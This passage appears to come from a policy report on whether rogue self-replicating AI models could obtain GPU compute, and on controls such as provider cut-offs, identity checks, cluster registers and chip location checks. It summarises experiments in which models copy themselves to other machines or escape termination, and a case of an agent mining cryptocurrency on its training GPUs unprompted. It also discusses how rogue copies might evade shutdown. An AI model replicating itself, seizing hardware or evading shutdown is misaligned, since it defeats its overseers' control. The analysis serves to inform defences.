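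The conditions were very favourable to replication. The researchers told the models to replicate, each target had one deliberate, fairly easy weakness and no other defences, and every target already had a suitable GPU, which most servers on the internet lack. A cybersecurity expert quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* compared the test environment to soft jelly and said that sending 100 GB through a company's network after every break-in would be very noticeable. That objection is strong for a large model in an ordinary office network. It is weaker for a model with 27 billion weights, which takes up about 14 GB at four bits per weight, and weaker still for rented GPU servers, whose customers load large models all the time.

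Copies could continue the process, but not reliably. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19% of runs on the first target, 9% on the second and 6% on the third. If those rates are independent, about one attempt in a thousand would get through all three. Air and colleagues also report a run in which Qwen3.6-27B moved through three new machines in the US, Finland and India in under three hours, with no human help after the first instruction. That run shows that a chain is possible, but a single success is little evidence of how often it would work. For the population to grow, each copy must produce more than one new copy on average before somebody removes it. At a success rate of 6%, that takes about 17 suitable targets per copy.

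#### Cheap devices

In October 2026 Anthropic published research on whether small models could spread across household devices. Its researchers ran a version of Google's Gemma 4 with 26 billion weights, slowly, by splitting it across 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each. In a separate experiment, they asked models to spread through a simulated network of eight machines. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model, reached all eight in four of five trials, but with so few trials its true success rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 95%. Smaller models completed individual steps but not the whole sequence.

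Anthropic expected a small model to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026, and predicted that a population of such models would double every few days. ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) quotes the company's warning that such a replicator "would be challenging to shut down". Nolan also reports objections from Gregory Kurtzer, chief executive of the software company CIQ, who pointed out that Anthropic's own test software started the programs, the researchers told them to spread, and the target machines required no password.

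Kurtzer is right that the experiments don't demonstrate the headline claim, because the model that spread wasn't small and didn't have to spread through the devices that ran a small model. The TV box experiment does show that a useful model can run on hardware that no count of AI chips includes, which is a more limited finding but still important for controls.

#### Whether models try

These experiments measure what models can do when asked. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) instead placed models in situations that might lead them to replicate. In one setting, an agent managing a busy service could legitimately add copies to handle the load. In another, the agent faced termination and had to escape. Success rates were much lower in the second setting, and many models scored zero.

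In one case outside such tests, an agent called ROME, built by researchers linked to Alibaba, used GPUs assigned to its training to mine cryptocurrency during training, though nobody had told it to. The researchers attributed this to a side effect of reinforcement learning, according to Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment*. ROME did not copy itself and already had access to the GPUs, and Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged the unusual traffic. The case is therefore better evidence that a large provider can detect such behaviour than that a model can find hardware elsewhere.

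### The dispute over access to GPUs

People who study this threat disagree about whether rogue models could keep enough hardware to matter. Those who expect the models to be shut out argue that computing power is the easiest thing to take away from them. Governments may struggle to stop online crime, but they can make it hard to spend the proceeds on GPUs. A rogue population would also leave more traces as it did more work, and legitimate companies would have vastly more hardware and could use their own models to hunt for the rogue ones. The rogue models' position would worsen over time, because sellers would check buyers of new chips more carefully.

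Others argue that the number of sellers would make controls hard to enforce. A buyer can get gaming cards and eight-GPU servers from many firms in many countries, and some of those firms ask buyers few questions. A government would have to control all of these sales, and countries that wanted the business could keep looser rules. Small, independent groups of copies of the model would also be hard to eliminate, much as police rarely eliminate a whole network of hackers.

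People who think the remainder is enough generally claim that nobody could reduce rogue models' share of the world's GPUs to zero, not that it would reach even 5%, which would be about a million H100e. The middle estimate above is 0.2%, so both sides can be right. A rogue population could survive for a long time with far too little hardware to compete with a large laboratory.

Much then depends on how dangerous a small surviving population would be. If staying hidden takes expert hacking, a model capable of it might cause more harm inside its developer's systems, where it has more computing power and access. This is an argument for watching models before they escape, with control over GPU rental as a second line of defence. If moderate skill is enough, rogue models could appear well before the most dangerous abilities do, and the early ones might be mostly a nuisance, like a persistent spam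 operation.

Developers have moved towards treating replication as less urgent in their policies, even as models' test results have risen. Air and colleagues note that Anthropic once listed autonomous replication among the abilities that would trigger stricter safeguards, then downgraded it, and removed it from those thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer holds up a release. By contrast, Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, told the Guardian that the world was quickly approaching a point at which nobody could shut down a rogue AI, according to Futurism. His group's results show that models are getting better at copying themselves, but nobody in the experiments tried to remove the copies, so the results can't show whether anyone could.

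### Two earlier shutdowns

#### McColo, 2008

In 2008 much of the world's spam came from botnets, groups of infected computers that take instructions from a few control servers. A small Californian hosting firm called McColo housed the control servers of three of the largest botnets, Srizbi, Mega-D and Rustock, according to Help Net Security's *Major spam botnets yet to recover after host shut-down*. On 11 November McColo's internet suppliers cut it off, after a journalist asked about its customers.

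Spam fell immediately. Spamhaus, an anti-spam organisation, saw about 60% fewer delivery attempts. Other reports of the drop ranged from 5% to 90%, and Spamhaus suspected the low figures came from places that counted spam only after filters had blocked most of it. Clayton, in *How much did shutting down McColo help?*, confirmed the drop in the mail of a medium-sized British internet provider. He also found that the shutdown had an unusually large effect on some improvised measures used to detect spam, so a fall in detected spam could be a misleading measure of the overall fall.

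The computers were still infected, however, and started sending spam again within hours when another network briefly reconnected McColo. Spam volumes had not recovered a week after the shutdown, but eWeek's *So Long McColo Lows, Oh Well* later reported that the security company Symantec was seeing as much spam as before the shutdown.

McColo had only a tiny share of the world's servers, but removing it worked because the botnets depended on it. Rogue copies of a model might have no such weak point, since each can hold the full weights and run without contacting the others, so they could be harder to shut down than the botnets were. Recovery would also be harder, because a botnet's control server can run on almost any computer, while a trillion-weight model needs expensive hardware. A closer equivalent of McColo would be a service that many rogue copies shared, such as a payment account or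 a broker that found them machines.

#### China's Bitcoin miners, 2021

China's crackdown on Bitcoin mining is closer in scale to an order covering the largest clouds. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimates miners' locations from their internet addresses. It put China's share of the world's mining power at about 45% just before the crackdown in May 2021 and at zero by July. The network's total computing power fell by roughly half, then returned to its earlier level by around the end of the year. The US share rose from about 17% in April to 35% in August.

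Some mining also continued in China. The Cambridge estimate of China's share was back to about a fifth of the world total by early 2022, even though mining was still banned. Miners can disguise their internet addresses, so the July estimate of zero was probably wrong. A control can therefore seem more effective than it is when its targets can influence the measurements.

The comparison with China's ban on Bitcoin mining fails because the miners owned their machines. They could ship them to Texas or Kazakhstan, so the world's mining capacity survived the ban. If Google obeys an order to cut off a customer, the chips stay with Google and the customer has to compete for capacity elsewhere. Miners also had a strong reason to restart, because Bitcoin pays out the same number of coins however few machines are mining. Many other countries welcomed them, whereas few hosts would knowingly accept a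 rogue model.

A model can move much faster than a miner, though. Miners needed months to ship their machines and find electricity for them. Kimi's 500 GB of weights would take about eight minutes to copy at one gigabyte a second. A model that had already found another server could be running there before the first provider finished investigating.

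## Extending restrictions to smaller providers and private machines

An order to the five hyperscalers leaves out about 29% of the world's AI computing power. A government can cover more by adding owners to the order, but it soon has to add many small ones. The table uses the ownership estimates for the end of 2025.

| Layer | Added coverage, percentage points | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave and SpaceX | 7 | 2 firms |
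| Next 15 neoclouds in the US and Europe | At most 4 | 15 firms |
| Chinese owners | 5 | Firms that answer to the Chinese government |
| Smaller neoclouds, sovereign projects, other companies, laboratories | At least 12 | Dozens of clouds and an unknown number of other owners |
| Vast.ai and Salad (overlaps with the row above) | At most 0.13 | 2 firms |
| Decentralised networks | No figure | Each provider separately |
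| Gaming cards with at least 24 GB | Outside the total (0.3–1.6 million H100e) | Owners of 2.6–4 million cards |

CoreWeave and SpaceX add about 3.5 points each, while the next 15 firms add less than 0.3 each on average.

However, the number of chips a firm owns is a poor guide to whether a government should extend restrictions to it next. Adding a national laboratory with 5,000 chips increases coverage as much as adding a small cloud with 5,000 chips, but only the cloud would rent to a stranger. The middle estimate in the previous section implies that new customers can rent from a pool of about 400,000 H100e outside the five firms. Vast.ai and Salad would make up between 1% and 7% of that pool, which is a lot to cover by regulating two companies.

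### Duties on small clouds and marketplaces

The obvious duties to extend to smaller providers are those that large clouds already perform: identifying customers, recording what they rent, and cutting them off when the law requires it. Heim and colleagues propose checking only customers who buy large amounts of computing power, so their checks would miss a rogue model that rents one server.

A government could instead tie the check to the size of the machine. Anyone renting a machine with enough memory for a trillion-weight model (about 500 GB), even for an hour, would have to prove who they are. This would cost a marketplace very little. Vast.ai keeps roughly 20 cents of each dollar customers spend, so at the median prices above it earns about $6.70 an hour from a machine with eight H100s. If a check cost $1, Vast.ai would earn that back in nine minutes of rental, compared with 15 hours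 for a single RTX 3090.

Because the duty applies to the rental, it covers old chips as well as new ones. It does not cover smaller models that fit on one GPU, or owners who find renters without a marketplace. Its effectiveness also depends on the quality of the check, since better image generators may help AI models pass the kind of check they have failed in tests.

Providers would also have to share what they learn. In the earlier example of 50 providers that each refuse a rogue model 95% of the time, warning the others immediately after the first refusal would cut the model's chance of being accepted somewhere from 92% to 5%. That is the best case, because it assumes the others would recognise the same applicant under a new name. A shared list would make mistakes much more serious, because one wrong entry could shut an innocent customer out of the whole market.

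Ansari suggests that intermediaries have more power over inference than anyone else. Of the 20 mechanisms in the taxonomy described earlier, ten could be central tools for a platform, compared with seven for a national regulator, five for an international agreement and one for voluntary self-regulation. Ansari made these ratings alone. The platforms are services such as Amazon's Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI, which handle every request to a model. Vast.ai only rents out the machine, so perhaps four of the ten tools would work there: identity checks, control over access, limits on where a job runs, and the power to end it.

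The large platforms filter model output in different ways. Amazon sells a filter that customers configure themselves, Anthropic filters on its own servers, and OpenAI offers a separate service that the customer's software has to call. Ansari concludes that a regulator would need a rule for each design. Dozens of small clouds would add more designs, so an order to stop serving a customer would be easier to extend to them than a rule about filtering.

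Platforms can also enforce rules that a model's developer doesn't. In addition to Anthropic's own filters, Google checks for child sexual abuse material in images that its cloud customers send to Claude. For certain models, Google also keeps prompts and answers for 60 days. But the rules for a model then depend on who sells it, and customers can choose the seller with the fewest.

### Decentralised networks and private machines

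Ansari expects distributed inference to weaken many controls, for three reasons. Mixtures of experts make a large model's activity look more like ordinary traffic. Decentralised networks can split one request among machines in several countries. Many small sites can together do as much work as a large one, while each is too small to attract attention. Rules that apply by country are weakened most, since the machine in any one country may hold only a fragment of the model.

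The last reason is the strongest, because the 725 servers discussed in the previous section could run more than 20,000 agents from 725 different buildings. The argument about splitting requests is weaker than it looks, because most decentralised services don't split them and Ansari's examples include Together AI, an ordinary company that a regulator can contact.

Ansari points out that a decentralised network at least has an identity that somebody can monitor. On Akash, for example, a regulator could use the blockchain's records to work out which provider to contact, though a provider abroad may ignore the request.

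When a model runs on a private computer with no connection to a commercial service, a regulator has no shared account system or request log to use, and no operator to regulate other than the owner. Ansari proposes governing the hardware instead, by knowing who has the chips or building controls into them.

### A register of large clusters

The most detailed proposal for a register comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who want to halt the development of superintelligent AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty led by the US and China. Every cluster above 16 H100e would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Countries would have 120 days to submit a list of the chips' locations, types and serial numbers, and would update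 it at least every 90 days.

The limit applies to memory as well as arithmetic, so a cluster with more than 1,280 GB of fast memory also counts. Machines belong to the same cluster if they share a site, have links faster than 25 gigabits a second, or work together on one job. DumpsterCluster, the group of 128 second-hand chips described earlier, has 2,048 GB, so it would have to register. A chain of home computers could count as a cluster too, but it would have no single owner to register it.

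The register would cover cloud providers, companies and laboratories, including chips they already own. Owners who don't register would be harder to find. Scher and colleagues think that sites with 100,000 chips are easy to find and that sites with 10,000 are probably fairly easy. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult. To find these, investigators would rely on sales records, whistleblowers and interviews with the technicians who build data centres.

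The number of sites matters as well. If the 5.8 million H100e outside the five hyperscalers were in clusters averaging 1,000 H100e, there would be 5,800 clusters to inspect, and if the average were 100, there would be 58,000. By comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors a little over 700 nuclear facilities.

Scher and colleagues designed the limit of sixteen H100e for training, and it is sensible for that purpose. Sixteen H100s running at half their peak speed would take two years to perform the 10²⁴ operations at which the treaty would ban a training run. The limit is very generous for inference, because sixteen H100s can hold two copies of Kimi K2.6 and serve about 60 agents with long conversations. Scher and colleagues mention eight H100e as a possible lower limit, but a standard server with eight H100s would remain exempt if the rule still applied only above the limit.

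A register records where chips are, but a registered cloud can still rent a server to a rogue model. The treaty would therefore have inspectors check what the chips are doing. At first, inspectors would need physical access, because current chips lack the security features to report their activity reliably from a distance.

### Location checks and licences in the chips

#### How a location check works

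Modern GPUs can prove their identity with a cryptographic signature. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a method that combines this with timing. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message and measures how long the signed reply takes. Since no signal travels faster than light,

distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2.

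A chip that answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 km of it. Shenzhen is about 2,500 km away, so a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. A chip can delay its reply to seem further away, but it can't seem closer, because no signal travels faster than light. Real networks are slower than light, so this location check needs trusted servers near the places where chips are supposed to be.

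Researchers have demonstrated the method on H100s, so it can work on some chips that Nvidia has already sold. It helps against smuggling because it shows where a chip is, but it can't detect whether a chip in the right data centre is running a rogue model.

#### The Chip Security Act

The US Chip Security Act would make such checks, or alternatives to them, a condition of export. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November that the Senate had included the act in its version of the annual defence bill. Congressional leaders have since agreed to keep it and two other chip bills in the final package. Congress had not voted on that package by early December, but Eastland notes that it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

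The final text may differ from the version that Huizenga, one of the bill's sponsors, offered in June. His *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) gives the Commerce Department a year to issue the rules, so if the law were signed at the end of December, the rules would be due by the end of 2027. Exporters could satisfy them with regular audits or sworn inventories, which require no new technology. An earlier, stricter House version would have required location verification within 180 days, according to the bill tracker PolicyRisk.

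The June text leaves out most of what an inference control would need. It does not direct the department to require a kill switch, a geographic lock or changes to the hardware. It exempts chips inside the US and chips that their makers neither designed nor marketed for AI data centres. The second exemption would presumably cover gaming cards. A chip already abroad would come under the rules only if somebody re-exported it or transferred it within the country where it is located.

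Under one provision, the department could keep a record of the location and current user of each exported chip, with no minimum cluster size. This could still help an investigator looking for a model on a small foreign cloud find out who has the machines. But if "user" means the cloud and not its customers, the record would not show who rented the machines.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues in *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* that attackers could use the checks to locate chips in military systems, or even to disable them. The risk of attackers disabling chips is more serious with a remote off-switch than with audits or timing checks. The June text says the department need not require anything that would meaningfully weaken a chip's security.

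Nvidia has moved towards tracking before the law requires it, although an industry group that includes Nvidia had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible. Eastland reports that Nvidia now plans to make neoclouds outside the US adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report the location of chips for US government audits. Nvidia can pressure dozens of small clouds because they want its next chips, but it has much less influence over someone who bought a used GPU.

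#### Chips that need permission to run

A stronger control would be a licence built into the chip, so that the chip would stop working unless it regularly received a signed permission. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that controls good enough to deter a state that feared getting caught would take two to five years to develop. Weaker versions might take only months. They had seen no significant progress in the year after that estimate. Once the controls were developed, new chips would still have to replace old ones. They think engineers could upgrade existing chips in one or two years, but only if governments already knew where those chips were.

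If every new chip had such a control and the world's stock grew g-fold each year, the share covered after t years would be

1 − 1/gᵗ.

At the 2025 growth rate, with g at about 3, coverage would reach 67% after one year and 89% after two. But the number of old chips would hardly fall in that time, and a rogue model needs only eight of them. Data centres also sell their old chips, so the uncontrolled ones would gradually move to smaller owners that governments know less about. Scher and colleagues would treat even broken chips as working until inspectors confirmed that they had been destroyed.

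Another design would limit how many other chips each chip can exchange data with at high speed. Heim and colleagues suggest this as a way to prevent large training runs without restricting smaller uses. It would therefore do little to restrict inference on a single server.

### Open-weight models and the case against provider controls

Ansari cites Alexander's argument that capable open-weight models make controls on cloud providers partly obsolete, because people can run the models without a large cloud. Ansari also cites Gomes, who argues that restricting access to open-weight models without governing hardware just moves the risk elsewhere.

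Caputo (2025) raises a related worry in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*. Regulators have been able to watch a few large developers because progress came from ever larger training runs. If progress came from other methods, many more firms could build leading models, and rules written for a few large developers would become ineffective or too broad. Chip ownership had not spread out in this way by the end of 2025, when the hyperscalers' share was still rising.

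Heim and colleagues accept that any given level of ability gets cheaper over time. They reply that as long as more computing power produces better models, a small number of firms will build the best ones, and governments can regulate those firms. This argument is convincing for closed models but less so for open-weight ones, since anyone with one suitable server can run Kimi K2.6, even though very few firms could train it.

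A better version of the reply is that computing power still limits how much work a model can do. A service with millions of users needs data centres whether its model is open or closed. Models can also solve harder problems when they reason for longer or make many attempts, so the owner of a large cluster gets more out of the same weights. A criminal group trying to break into thousands of companies before those companies install a security update would need many machines at once.

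Someone with more time can often do without many servers, because one server can make a hundred attempts in a row. Provider controls therefore limit urgent or very large jobs much more than jobs that can wait. Even Scher and colleagues, whose treaty is one of the strictest proposals, consider it infeasible to stop people from using models whose weights are already public. They would restrict further training of those models instead.

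### Privacy, competition and the right to own hardware

Monitoring requests intrudes on privacy more than checking who rents a machine, because it can reveal what people ask a model about their health or business. Ansari compares monitoring individual requests to communications surveillance and considers it unresolved whether privacy laws such as the EU's would allow enough of it for effective enforcement. Identity checks also create a privacy risk, because each small cloud that stores customers' identity documents is another place where they could be stolen.

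Fixed compliance costs fall hardest on small firms. Suppose compliance takes a team that costs $1 million a year. A cloud with 1,000 H100s, all rented at $2.40 an hour, earns about $21 million a year, so the team would cost nearly 5% of its revenue. CoreWeave would pay about 0.02%. Strict rules could drive small clouds out of business and leave the hyperscalers with even more of the market. Heim and colleagues warn that large companies might try to influence the rules for that purpose. They want limits on what information regulators can demand and a right to challenge decisions in court.

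Hardware owners also object to the proposed treaty because, although they would still own their chips, those with a small cluster might have to move it to a monitored data centre and use it remotely. The US government might have to pay compensation if it took private property. Few individuals own more than 16 H100e, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the treaty would mostly affect companies and universities.

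A rule against running small models at home would be far more intrusive. It would have to cover millions of gaming cards and require either their owners to register or their computers to report what they were running. The models are already on many of these machines, so the government would also need some way to search them. The likely gain is small by comparison, because a few home computers can't support a large operation.

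Applying strict rules only to large clouds could push customers towards small ones. Most of these customers would be lawful businesses avoiding paperwork or protecting confidential data. If 1% of the work on the hyperscalers' chips moved, it would need about 142,000 H100e, more than three times the middle estimate of what is free elsewhere. At first, this would fill the spare machines and raise prices, making it harder for a rogue model to find a server. Within a few years, small clouds would probably use the extra revenue to buy more chips, increasing the share of chips the rules don't cover.

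Applying the same basic duties to every firm that rents out large machines would remove much of the reason to switch providers within a country, but customers could still go abroad. Ansari notes that the rules against money laundering have the same problem, and that countries manage it only through international bodies that took about thirty years to build up across more than 200 jurisdictions.
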